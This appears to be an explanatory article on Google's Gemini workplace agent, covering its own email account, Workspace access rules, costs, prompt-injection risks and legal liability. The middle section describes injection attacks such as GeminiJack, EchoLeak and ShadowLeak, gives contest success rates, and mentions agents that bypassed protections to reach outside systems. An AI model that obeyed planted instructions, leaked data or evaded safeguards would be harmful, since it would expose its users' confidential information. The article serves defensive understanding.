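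The agent's address doesn't show who asked for the message, whether anyone checked it or whether the agent has authority to agree a price. An ordinary address doesn't prove that a person wrote the message either. The subdomain identifies only some of the software that writes to the supplier, because an assistant with Maria's permission can write from her address.

If the supplier replies "Are you sure about £54?", the question goes to the agent, and Maria sees it only if the agent copied her in or passes it on. Companies could avoid many misunderstandings by having each agent sign its messages with the name of a responsible employee. An address that receives replies from a supplier may also receive messages from strangers, including people who want to misdirect the agent.

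### What Google left open

The launch left several practical questions about the account unsettled.

- **Which agents get one.** Europa Press wrote that Gemini joins a team with its own Workspace account if a company configures it that way. Guyot (2026), in *Google donne une adresse e-mail et un agenda à Gemini*, likewise wrote only that the agent "can" have its own work tools. The account is therefore probably optional, but it is unclear whether every coworker agent gets the full set of services or whether some have only an address and storage.
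- **Whether administrators can switch services off one at a time.** A company might want an agent that edits documents but can't email anyone outside. Administrators can already turn many Workspace applications on or off for groups of employees, so it would be surprising if they couldn't do the same for agents.
- **When companies can have one.** Blanco couldn't tell from Google's post whether coworker agents were in preview, like the Gemini agent itself, or generally available.
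- **Whether each agent needs its own licence.** Companies generally pay for Workspace by the user. If Google counted agents as users, a company with 200 employees and 50 coworker agents would need a quarter more licences than before. Blanco found no prices in the post.

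## How does a company deploy the agent, limit it and pay for it?

The Gemini agent began in private preview, and Google executives reportedly told analysts to expect general availability around the end of October or early November 2026. *Google lance l'agent Gemini* (Fernandez, 2026) reported on 16 October that the release date and price were still unknown, so Google doesn't seem to have promised this timing publicly.

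It is unclear whether the agent's release happened. No announcement of it from November or December has been found, and the latest article found on Google's plans for workplace agents, dated 1 December, is about other companies' agents. Google made two related tools generally available on 24 November, but that was not the release of the agent itself.

Google Cloud normally provides previews "as is", with limited support, and may change or withdraw them. The warehouse company could reasonably let a preview agent write its progress reports, but relying on one for its orders would be unwise.

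### Setting it up

An administrator would probably start by buying Gemini Enterprise subscriptions, since each employee needs one to use the agent. At the 2025 price of $30 per person a month, a company with 200 employees would pay $6,000 a month, or $600 a month for a trial with 20 people in purchasing and construction. The price may have changed, since *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reported new subscription options in August.

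In most products of this kind, the administrator next approves each connector for the company. Each employee then signs in, which limits the agent to that employee's own access. The most important decision is whether the agent may change things in the connected system or only read them. A cautious administrator could make every connector read-only for the first month, see what people ask for, and then allow changes where they would save real work.

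The administrator also chooses which AI models the agent may use. Barring the most expensive one can cost the company more than it saves. Suppose the expensive model produces a good set of slides for £5, while a cheap one takes four attempts at 50p each. The company saves £3 on computing with the cheap model. But if an employee paid £20 an hour spends 15 minutes finding the faults in each of the three bad versions, that time costs the company £15 in wages.

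The main decision about skills is who may publish them to the whole company. If everyone can, the company will soon have several slightly different skills for progress reports, and the agent will have to choose among them. Whoever reviews a department's new skills could also delete the duplicates.

Creating a coworker agent takes the most thought, because someone has to define its role, share the right folders with it and name an employee who is responsible for it. The shelving agent could write only to colleagues for its first few weeks, then draft emails to the supplier for Maria to send, and email the supplier itself only once she rarely has to correct its drafts.

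The administrator should also plan how to stop the agent. Suspending its Workspace account should cut off its email and files, but the agent may still have a separate login to Jira or Salesforce. A list of every system the agent can reach would save a lot of time if something goes wrong.

### The finance and legal versions

Kurian announced versions for finance and law that come with suitable skills and connectors, so companies in those fields may be able to skip some of this work. Before choosing one, a firm should ask Google which skills, data providers and document systems it covers. A connector to a financial data provider, for instance, often works only for firms that already pay for the data.

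Many law firms keep their files in specialised systems such as iManage or NetDocuments, which can enforce "ethical walls". These stop lawyers who act for one client from opening the files of another client with opposing interests. A connector can enforce these walls each time the agent opens a file, but a coworker agent that serves both clients' legal teams could still reveal one team's information to the other from its memory. Each team therefore needs its own agent.

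### What Agent Gateway checks

Agent Gateway sits between a company's agents and the tools they use. Thota and Calder presented it in November as part of one set of security controls, together with the two tools that Google released that day. Google's version may differ in detail, but gateways of this kind usually work as follows. Suppose the shelving agent tries to email an order to the supplier:

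1. The gateway checks the agent's digital identity and looks it up in the company's register of agents.
2. It checks whether this agent may use this tool. The shelving agent may send email, for example, but not change personnel records.
3. It checks the details of the request against the company's rules, such as a list of suppliers the agent may write to.
4. It scans the content for material that shouldn't leave the company, such as bank details.
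5. It lets the request through, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval, and records the decision.

An order with the wrong price could pass all of these checks. The company could add a rule that holds any order above £20,000. That would catch the order for the 400 shelving units at £54 each, but only because the mistake happens to raise the total from £19,200 to £21,600. The rule would miss the same mistake in an order for 300 units, because the total would still be under £20,000.

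A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. If Maria connects an AI assistant from another company to her Gmail, its requests may go directly from that company's servers to Google's. In that case, the limits on the assistant depend on what Google lets outside agents do in Workspace.

### How other companies' agents reach Workspace

Until recently, outside agents mostly reached Workspace through its REST APIs, the programming interfaces Google built for ordinary apps. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general availability of two alternatives on 24 November. The Workspace MCP servers run on Google's computers and suit agents that work online. The Workspace CLI, or command-line interface, is for agents that run on a programmer's machine or in a sandbox.

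Both come with logs, controls for administrators and requests for the user's confirmation, which developers previously had to build themselves. The MCP servers can also return a summary instead of the raw data, so the agent's model has less text to process. This saves money, but the agent can't use details that the summary leaves out.

The servers allow much less than the REST APIs in some applications. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, compared the two, and the main differences were these:

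| Application | What an outside agent can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and read mail, write drafts, apply labels | Send, reply, forward or edit an existing draft |
| Drive | Find, read, create and copy files | Move, rename, share or delete files |
| Calendar | Create, change and delete events | Create or share whole calendars |
| Chat | Search and send messages | Manage group spaces |
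| Sheets | Edit values and formulas, make charts | Create a new spreadsheet, except through Drive |
| Docs, Slides and Tasks | Almost everything that ordinary apps can | Little of importance |

Smith regards the gaps in Gmail and Drive as defects, and I agree that they are for developers. If Maria asks for a change to a draft, the agent has to write a second one and leave the first in place. The agent can write a report but can't put it in the right folder or share it with the team.

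The same gaps are useful to a cautious company. An outside agent that misreads the price of the shelving can leave a bad draft, but Maria still has to press "Send". The protection is incomplete, because an agent that can't email the supplier can still delete a meeting or post the wrong price in a group chat.

Companies also can't assume that every outside agent has these limits. The tools for sending email are available only to Google's partners, and Smith noted that Anthropic already advertises sending, replying and forwarding in its Workspace connector for Claude. Google hasn't said who qualifies as a partner. An administrator therefore has to check what each product can do, even if two products request the same permission from Maria.

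### The rules from 1 February 2027

Outside agents will have to use the new tools from 1 February 2027 under the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, which Google has added to its contract with developers who use its programming interfaces. According to Smith, the addendum covers any tool connected to Workspace that "is or is driven by an AI Agent", an AI model or an "AI Harness", meaning the software around a model.

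This definition covers a start-up that sells an email assistant, and the warehouse company if it builds an agent for its own staff. Smith thinks it plausibly covers a hobbyist's script that feeds an inbox to a language model, but Google hasn't addressed that case. Software without AI, such as a nightly backup, can keep running as before.

The addendum has four main requirements:

- **Access.** Agents must reach Workspace through Google's MCP servers. The sentence that Smith quotes doesn't mention the CLI, but Faisal (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers*, reported that it also counts. Faisal is probably right, since Google presents the CLI as one of its two managed routes for agents.
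- **Disclosure.** Developers may not disguise an agent as ordinary software. The form for registering an app with Google now has a box to tick if the app uses AI.
- **Use of data.** An agent may process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user has authorised, and the developer must delete the data when the user disconnects. Developers may not use it to train or test models, or to build a product that competes with Workspace.
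- **Memory.** Google can require developers to delete certain material after 30 days. This includes search indexes, user profiles and maps of an organisation that the developer has built from Workspace data.

Google can restrict or cut off a tool that breaks the rules about access or disguise, or suspend the developer's account. The REST APIs will still accept an agent's requests up to the limits of the free tier, but the developer will be in breach of contract. The opening description of the change in Faisal's article, that Google is shutting off direct access for agents, is therefore overstated.

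The memory rule may be the most burdensome. An outside assistant that has indexed five years of supplier contracts might have to rebuild the index every month or do without it. Google's own coworker agents have persistent storage, and the addendum presumably doesn't apply to them, because it governs how other developers use Google's interfaces.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared the change to a toll gate with Gemini already on the other side. He expects it to be an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid for agents' access. Google has a good security argument for sending agents through servers that keep logs and prompt for confirmation, but security is a less convincing reason for the ban on building competing products.

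Companies that only buy agents also need to prepare, and KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents* lists five checks for administrators to make before the deadline. They can start by listing every app with access to Workspace and asking each supplier whether its app uses AI and will have switched by February. Scripts that employees wrote for themselves are easier to miss, and some may slow down or stop working without anyone knowing why.

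### What outside agents will pay

In May, Google announced its plan for usage tiers in *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (2026). It expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier, and promised 90 days' notice before charging for heavier use. It has kept that promise, since the charges start on 1 April 2027, 128 days after the November announcement. Developers have only 69 days to prepare for the new access rules.

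The Standard Tier is free, but Google limits each project, usually a single app, to 5,000 requests a day to the Drive MCP server. The Scaled Tier has higher limits and, from April, charges for every request, with no free allowance. A company can ask for higher limits on the REST APIs for its internal software, but not on the MCP servers.

If the warehouse company's home-made agent needs 100 Drive requests for each job, it can do 50 jobs a day for free. At 60 jobs, the company has to move to the Scaled Tier and pay for all 6,000 requests. Parekh gives prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, so the company would pay between 60 cents and $3 a day, which is trivial compared with the cost of running the model. A company whose consumer assistant has ten million users, each generating 20 requests a day, would pay between $20,000 and $100,000 a day. The charges therefore matter mostly to large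 AI companies.

Google also counts most requests that fail because a tool reports an error, so an agent that keeps repeating a mistake costs money and gets nothing done. It can use up the free allowance quickly. The Drive server accepts up to 1,000 changes a minute for one user, and at that rate a faulty agent would reach the daily limit in five minutes.

### What the Gemini agent costs

Google reportedly includes the Gemini agent in Gemini Enterprise subscriptions at no extra charge. That would cover an employee who occasionally asks for a briefing, but it is not yet clear whether Google will charge separately for coworker agents or very long tasks.

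A flat price is hard to sustain for heavy use. A job of 200 steps can process about 20 million tokens. At an illustrative $1 per million, it would cost Google $20 to run, two-thirds of a $30 monthly subscription. An employee might start one such job a week, while a coworker agent could run several every night. So Google will probably limit what the subscription covers and charge for the rest.

Companies already have some ways to control what they spend on Gemini Enterprise. The features Kelly reported in August belong to "FinOps", the practice of tracking cloud computing costs and holding the people who incur them accountable. The controls for the agent reportedly include spending caps that pause an agent when it reaches its limit, and a way to charge costs to individual departments.

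A company can easily bill a department for a coworker agent that works only for that department. If purchasing and construction share the shelving agent, the company has to split the bill by which department asked for each job. Otherwise purchasing pays for construction's requests, and construction has no reason to make fewer of them.

### When an agent reaches its cap in the middle of a job

A spending cap protects the budget, but it can stop an agent at a bad moment. The prices in this example are invented. The shelving agent has a cap of £200 a month and has already spent £188 when the warehouse opening moves from March to May. Maria asks it to tell 40 suppliers. Each message costs 50p because the agent has to read the supplier's contract and work out a new delivery date.

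The remaining £12 pays for 24 messages, and then the agent pauses. The other 16 suppliers, whose messages would cost another £8, still plan to deliver in March. If the warning goes to an administrator who is on holiday, these suppliers' lorries may arrive at a building site.

If the software paused the agent after it sent the 24th message but before it recorded sending it, that supplier may get the message again when the job resumes. A duplicate email is only a nuisance, but a duplicate order could be expensive.

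If the agent prepared all the messages before sending any, it would avoid most of this problem. If each message costs 45p to prepare and 5p to send, the £12 runs out after 26 drafts. No supplier has heard anything by then, so they all still have the same date, and Maria can raise the cap and let the agent finish. An alert at 80% of the cap would have given her even more time.

The pause may also come late. Google offers spending caps in AI Studio, its website for developers who build with Gemini models. PPC Land's *google finally adds gemini api spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reported that these caps take effect about ten minutes late. Customers pay for what they use in the meantime. If the agent's caps worked the same way and it handled two suppliers a minute, it would write to Maria's remaining 16 in eight minutes and finish the job for £208 before the cap stopped it. But 50 sub-agents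 each spending £1 a minute would go £500 over the cap before they stopped.

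## Can an outsider misdirect the agent by sending it an email?

An outsider can probably misdirect the agent by email at least some of the time. Security researchers have done this to earlier Gemini products and to assistants from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Google doesn't claim to have made it impossible. In the technique, called prompt injection, someone puts text into material that an agent will read, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. No outside researcher appears to have published such a test of the agent Google announced in October 2026, which only selected customers could use at launch. The best evidence therefore comes from older products and from tests of the models that run such agents.

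### Why a model can take a message for an order

An ordinary email program displays a message without acting on its contents. A language model receives everything through a single input. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an email's body, a spreadsheet cell and the user's instruction as arriving in "one undifferentiated token stream".

Developers mark where the user's request ends and the email begins, and they train models to follow the user's instructions. This helps a lot, but models learn to do this from examples, whereas Drive applies a fixed rule when it checks who may open a file. An email unlike any of the training examples may therefore still misdirect the agent.

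The agent also cannot ignore every request it finds in an email. If the shelving supplier asks for the new warehouse's delivery address, the agent should probably send it, since Maria set it up to deal with suppliers. A request for a rival supplier's quotation could be worded in much the same way, so the agent has to work out what the company would want to tell the two apart.

### Strangers, private files and outgoing mail

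An agent that reads strangers' mail and the company's quotations but can't send anything might give Maria a misleading summary. It can't pass the quotations to a rival. If it can open the quotations and send mail but only colleagues can write to it, the rival has no direct way to ask for them. If it exchanges mail with strangers but has no access to private information, it has little to reveal. An agent that can read strangers' mail, open private files and send mail could follow a stranger's emailed instructions and send the files to that stranger.

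A mailbox tends to give an agent all three at once. Even if nobody shares a folder with the shelving agent, its inbox soon fills with price quotes from competing suppliers.

Removing the agent's ability to send email doesn't prevent every leak, either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that researchers at the security company Miggo had used a calendar invitation to make Gemini create a new event containing summaries of private meetings. In some companies' configurations, the outsider could see that event. The instructions in the invitation got past Google's filters because they looked plausible on their own. Google confirmed the flaw and has mitigated it. Google's MCP server for Gmail has no "send" tool, but this offers limited reassurance because outside agents can still create calendar events.

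Some attacks work without sending any data out. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that text in an email, a calendar event or a shared file could lead Gemini assistants to switch on an appliance in the user's home.

### One email and the places to stop it

Suppose a rival supplier emails a brochure to shelving@agents.company.com and, in the text, asks the agent for the other suppliers' quotations. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the defences that Google had in April for Gemini in Workspace. Google has probably carried them over to the new agent. These defences and the company's own settings could stop this email at five points.

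1. **The email arrives.** The company could accept mail only from suppliers it knows. This would stop the brochure, but it would also stop honest new suppliers, and it fails if Maria forwards the brochure to the agent herself.
2. **The software prepares the text for the model.** Google uses trained filters and separate language models to look for attacks. Its help page for administrators says that Gemini checks files for suspicious links or prompts before using them, and that it tells the user when it has left something out, as Google explains there. For agents that companies build on its platform, Google offers a filter called Model Armor, which The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* listed in April.
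3. **The model reads the brochure.** Google trains Gemini to disregard instructions inside data, which it calls "model hardening". If the training works here, the agent summarises the brochure and ignores the request.
4. **The agent tries to open the quotations.** Its permissions may not allow this. Google also has "tool chaining policies", which limit how an agent can combine tools. Such a policy might, for instance, stop an agent from opening confidential files in the same job in which it has read a stranger's email.
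5. **The agent tries to send them.** Google can require a person's confirmation before sensitive actions, and Maria would see a rival's address above a list of attachments. Agent Gateway could also refuse a recipient who isn't on the company's list.

The safeguards at the second and third points work only if the software detects the attack. Permissions, confirmation and lists of recipients apply to every message whether or not it does, so I would trust them more, although a tired employee can still confirm an action the attacker wants.

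Gavish wrote that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google uses its own testers and automated systems to find new attacks, and pays outsiders who report them. It then generates variations on each attack to retrain its filters, and runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without a defence. These measures are sensible, but Gavish gave no success rates, so a customer can't tell from the post how many attacks still get through.

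### Flaws in earlier office assistants

The most relevant case is GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that Noma Security found in June 2025, before Google launched the product under that name. An outsider could hide instructions in a document, a calendar invitation or an email. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reported that sending one such item was enough to exploit the flaw.

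The instructions then took effect when an employee made an ordinary search that brought up the outsider's text. Gemini followed the instructions, searched the company's Workspace data for sensitive terms and put what it found into its answer in a form that the employee's browser sent to an outside server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The search could draw on every source the company had connected for its staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

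Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search and indexing systems, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness. Noma published its account on 8 December 2025, about six months after reporting the flaw. Noma's researchers expect more such attacks, and point out that companies' tools for preventing data leaks weren't built to monitor an AI assistant.

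Microsoft and OpenAI had similar trouble that year:

- **EchoLeak** affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite. One email from outside could cause Copilot to retrieve other company data and send it out. The title of *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world attack of its kind on a production system. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no customer whom attackers had harmed.
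- **ShadowLeak** affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The instructions were in nearly invisible text, such as white letters on a white background, as ThaiCERT's *ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) explained. The security company Radware reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August.

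ShadowLeak sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer or the company's network could miss it entirely. The Gemini agent also runs in its maker's data centres, so a company will depend on Google's logs and alerts to notice a leak.

Companies have fixed these flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that text in a phone's notifications could also misdirect Gemini.

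### How often attacks succeed in tests

The largest recent test was a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

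An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also concealed it by giving the user an innocent-looking answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment requirement.

The contest organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and added Gemini 3 Pro to the test, which resisted them much better than its predecessor. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found far higher attack success rates for agents doing legal work. Attacks that redirected confidential emails to the wrong person were among the most effective, working up to 88.2% of the time on one agent.

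| Test | What counted as an attempt | Google's models | Most resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | Everything the participants tried | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| Replay (Dziemian and colleagues) | Attacks that had already worked on at least one model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45%; Gemini 3 Pro: 16% | Claude Opus 4.5: 2.5% |
| DTap, legal work | Planted instructions in the material for legal tasks | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.3% | Claude Opus 4.6: 9.5% |

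The rates differ so much partly because a contest includes thousands of clumsy attempts that a replay leaves out. The order of the models is more informative than any single percentage, and Google's models were well behind Anthropic's in all three tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro in the legal tasks, at about 65%. None of these results covers Argon, the model Google has named for the new agent's long jobs.

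The contest also made attacks easier, because attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. A real outsider usually has to guess what the shelving agent can do.

Within the Claude family, the smaller models in the contest were easier to misdirect, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. If Google's smaller models follow the same pattern, routing simple tasks to Gemini Flash could be a poor choice when they involve email from strangers. A company might do better to have a more resistant model read outside mail, even if a cheaper one could summarise it just as well.

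Some published figures are wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored recordings of the same agent runs and found that a reported attack success rate of 21.7% should have been 1.2%. The scoring software counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, for any purpose. By that method, the shelving agent would fail the test by sending an ordinary email to its usual supplier. In another case, a model with a reported rate of 62.8% had resisted every attack. Errors can also make an agent look safer than it is. One fault removed 91% of the attack texts before the agent saw them, but each was still counted as an attempt.

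Small tests can also miss attacks that sometimes succeed. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which studied combinations of defences over 26,222 runs, reports that zero successful attacks in 40 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.8%. A vendor that reports "no successful attacks" should also say how many it tried.

### What the defences cost

An agent that refuses to read any email is safe from attacks by email, but it can't help the user with email either. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that newer tests therefore check whether an agent finishes the user's job as well as whether it resists the attacker. One model in the DTap legal tests had a fairly low attack success rate of 30.9% only because it couldn't take in enough text and missed the planted instructions. It would presumably have missed some of the user's documents too.

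Gavish claims that model hardening reduced successful attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but he published no measurements. Small losses are also hard to detect. If a defence makes one harmless job in 50 fail, a test of 40 harmless jobs has a 45% chance of showing no failures.

Filters can block legitimate messages. If the shelving agent gets 100 emails a working day and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, one honest supplier goes unanswered every working day, while a real attack might come once a month. When Google excludes some content, it warns the user who asked Gemini for help. It's unclear who would see that warning when a coworker agent is working alone.

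Confirmation takes time. If the agent sends 60 emails a day and Maria needs 30 seconds to check each, she spends half an hour a day checking them, and after a few weeks of harmless emails she may stop reading them properly. Asking her only about new recipients and attachments would take much less time and still catch the request from the rival supplier. But a job that needs her approval at two in the morning has to wait until she gets to work.

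Dziemian and colleagues argue that better training won't be enough and that developers should design agents so that untrusted text can't control them. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tries this with email, using the open-source agent OpenClaw. One agent reads the mail but can't send any. It fills in a fixed form, which the software checks, and a second agent acts on the form without seeing the original message.

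For the shelving supplier, the form might have spaces for the product, the price and the delivery date, but no obvious place for a request for someone else's quotations. A false price could still get through, and the form might leave out a useful remark, such as a warning that the shelves won't fit through the warehouse door. Google's sub-agents could in principle divide the work like this, but their shared memory and context would weaken the separation unless Google keeps untrusted text out of them.

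### What changes when the agent has its own address

An attack on Maria's personal assistant could reach everything Maria can open. An attack on the shelving agent reaches only its quotations and its own mailbox, provided colleagues are careful about what they share with it. This is a strong argument for giving an agent its own account.

On the other hand, a stranger can write to the agent directly and can tell from the address that software will read the message. GeminiJack needed an employee to run a search. *LivePI* (2026) tests what happens when an outsider's email reaches a mailbox that an agent monitors, but it also starts with a user asking the agent to check its recent mail and reply. A coworker agent may start work as soon as the email arrives, before any person has seen it.

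The stranger can also keep trying. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 messages succeeded would be 63%. But real attempts aren't independent. In the contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of more than 300 per scenario, and every attempt failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios reported. Anyone monitoring the shelving agent should also notice 200 strange messages.

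Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a close parallel to an email attack. The company's researchers posted a public message on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and a Google coding agent read it. They combined this weakness with two others to gain editing access to a whole Google Cloud project.

A misdirected coworker agent could also cause trouble for other companies. Its emails pass the usual checks for forgery, so a supplier would have little reason to doubt one that gives a new delivery address.

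Many companies could avoid most of this risk by closing the agent's address to outsiders, at least at first. Workspace administrators can already restrict who an employee's account can email or receive email from, and the same setting may work for agents. An agent that must deal with the public could have a separate account with no access to confidential files, and pass anything unusual to a person.

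After a successful attack, changing the agent's permissions may not be enough. A coworker agent has persistent storage, and researchers have shown with other agents that a planted instruction can remain in memory and take effect when the agent later retrieves it. The company would need to check the agent's saved notes and skills before letting it read its mail again.

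## Who is responsible in law for what the agent does?

A coworker agent has a name, an email address and an entry in the company directory, but it isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, be a party to a contract or be sued. The company that uses the agent is usually responsible for its messages and mistakes. Sometimes Google is responsible instead, and sometimes both are, in shares that depend on their contract.

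The word "agent" is confusing here because in law it means a person or firm with authority to act for someone else, as an estate agent does for a seller. Software has no such status. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, but a higher court would probably not accept the airline's argument either.

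The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, takes a similar view. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, it wrote that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The ICO called the report its "early thoughts", but it shows how the regulator is likely to respond to a company that blames its software.

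### Who pays for the wrong price?

The company and its supplier had already agreed on £48 a unit when the shelving agent confirmed an order at £54. Under English law, one mistaken email doesn't normally change an agreed price, and a supplier who knows the other side has made a mistake can't take advantage of it. The company therefore has a good chance of keeping its £2,400 if someone notices the error.

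If the company and the supplier hadn't agreed a price, and the agent had offered £54 based on an old quotation, the company would probably have to pay it. The company gave the agent an address on its own domain and let it place orders, so the supplier could reasonably treat the offer as the company's. The company could protect itself by telling suppliers in advance that orders above a certain value are binding only once a named employee has confirmed them.

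Recovering the money from Google would be harder, mainly because AI vendors rarely promise correct answers. The company would have to show that Google had broken some other term, and it would have a much better case if the agent had opened a file that its permissions should have blocked. Cloud contracts also usually cap what the supplier has to pay, often at about a year's fees. For 200 Gemini Enterprise subscriptions at the 2025 price, that cap would be $72,000, far more than the loss on the shelves.

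Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells businesses that they, and "for the most part" not the builder, are responsible for the personal data an agent handles. This is sound advice for a company choosing an agent, but the builder has duties too. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes compliance with data protection law as a minimum for both developers and deployers.

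### Controller and processor

Data protection law divides responsibility according to who makes the decisions. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as the "main decision makers". A processor handles the data for a controller and follows its instructions.

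Suppose the warehouse company creates a second coworker agent, orders@agents.company.com, to answer customers' emails about deliveries. One customer asks for a morning delivery because he has kidney dialysis every afternoon. The company is the controller, since it chose to have an agent read these emails. Google is most likely the processor, because it stores the emails and runs the model on the company's behalf. The agent is neither a controller nor a processor. Nor is the employee who set it up, because she was acting for the company.

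These roles can change. If Google used the customer's email for its own purposes, such as training a model, it would become a controller for that use. Google's cloud terms have ruled out such training without the customer's permission for some years. If the warehouse company and a delivery firm set up the agent together and jointly decided its purpose, they would be joint controllers. According to the ICO, they would have to set out who does what, though they wouldn't necessarily share the responsibility equally.

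As the controller, the company has to tell customers how it uses their information and have a lawful reason for doing so. If the agent is likely to create a high risk for them, the company must also assess that risk in writing before it starts. Several of the ICO's other points apply particularly well to an agent with a mailbox:

- **Access.** A company shouldn't give an agent information just because it might be useful later. The orders agent needs addresses and delivery times, but probably not ten years of complaints.
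- **Sensitive data.** The email about dialysis contains health information, which has extra legal protection. The company never asked for it, but the agent may now save it as a useful fact about the customer.
- **Copies and corrections.** Customers can ask for the data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. The company would have to search the agent's memory and notes as well as its mailbox. A wrong fact in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions, so correcting only the original email isn't enough.
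- **Decisions.** If the agent alone refused to let a customer pay in instalments, the refusal could count as an important automated decision. The customer would then have a right to know about it, to contest it and to ask for a person to step in.

If the agent reveals the dialysis appointments to somebody else, the customer can claim compensation from the company. He can also claim from Google if Google ignored the company's instructions or broke a duty that the law places on processors. When both are responsible for the same harm, he can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

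### What the ICO asked on launch day

On 8 October 2026, the day Google announced the Gemini agent, the ICO opened a general call for evidence on how organisations protect personal data when they use AI agents. The call was not aimed at Google's product. The timing was apparently a coincidence, since Stan (2026) reported the call in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* more than four hours before Google published Kurian's post.

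In another part of its announcement, the ICO listed Google among ten developers that had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data, for example by explaining more clearly how they use it. The ICO had also made enquiries about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute as the organisations the ICO had contacted, but not Google. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

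The call is a 37-page document for developers, companies that use agents, and legal and technical experts. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explained that each of its six themes comes with a description of the problem, the ICO's current expectations and a list of the evidence it wants. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo counted 30 requests across those lists:

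| Theme | Requests | An example of what the ICO wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | How logs record an agent's identity next to its actions |
| Transparency | 8 | How people can see what an agent did and whose data it used |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell customers about who is controller and who is processor |
| Automated decision-making | 5 | How logs help when a decision has several stages |
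| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | How companies check that a new use of data fits the original purpose |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How developers justify training the models that direct other agents |

Seven further questions cover adoption, including whether uncertainty about data protection law has delayed or stopped any company's plans.

One of the more practical requests is for session isolation, which means keeping one user's data out of another user's work. This is difficult for a coworker agent because it serves a whole team and has its own lasting memory. The orders agent might handle 80 customers a day, and one customer's data should not appear in a reply to another. But the agent should remember a road closure whichever customer mentioned it, so its software can't wipe the memory after every email.

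The ICO also asks about tamper-evident records. In a common design, the software calculates a short code from each log entry and the previous entry's code. If somebody later changes an entry, its code and all the codes after it no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so an outsider also needs to keep a copy of the latest code. This matters for the Gemini agent because Google runs it, presumably stores its logs, and might one day be in a dispute with the customer over what they show.

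Another request concerns agent identifiers with six parts. These could help where a name like "Shelving" would be ambiguous, for instance if two companies used it or the agent started several sub-agents.

The call closed on 20 November and creates no new legal duties. The ICO plans to use the answers in its guidance and in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will matter more than the call because the ICO will take it into account when enforcing the law. The code was still forthcoming on 13 November, when the ICO published a report on AI in online advertising.

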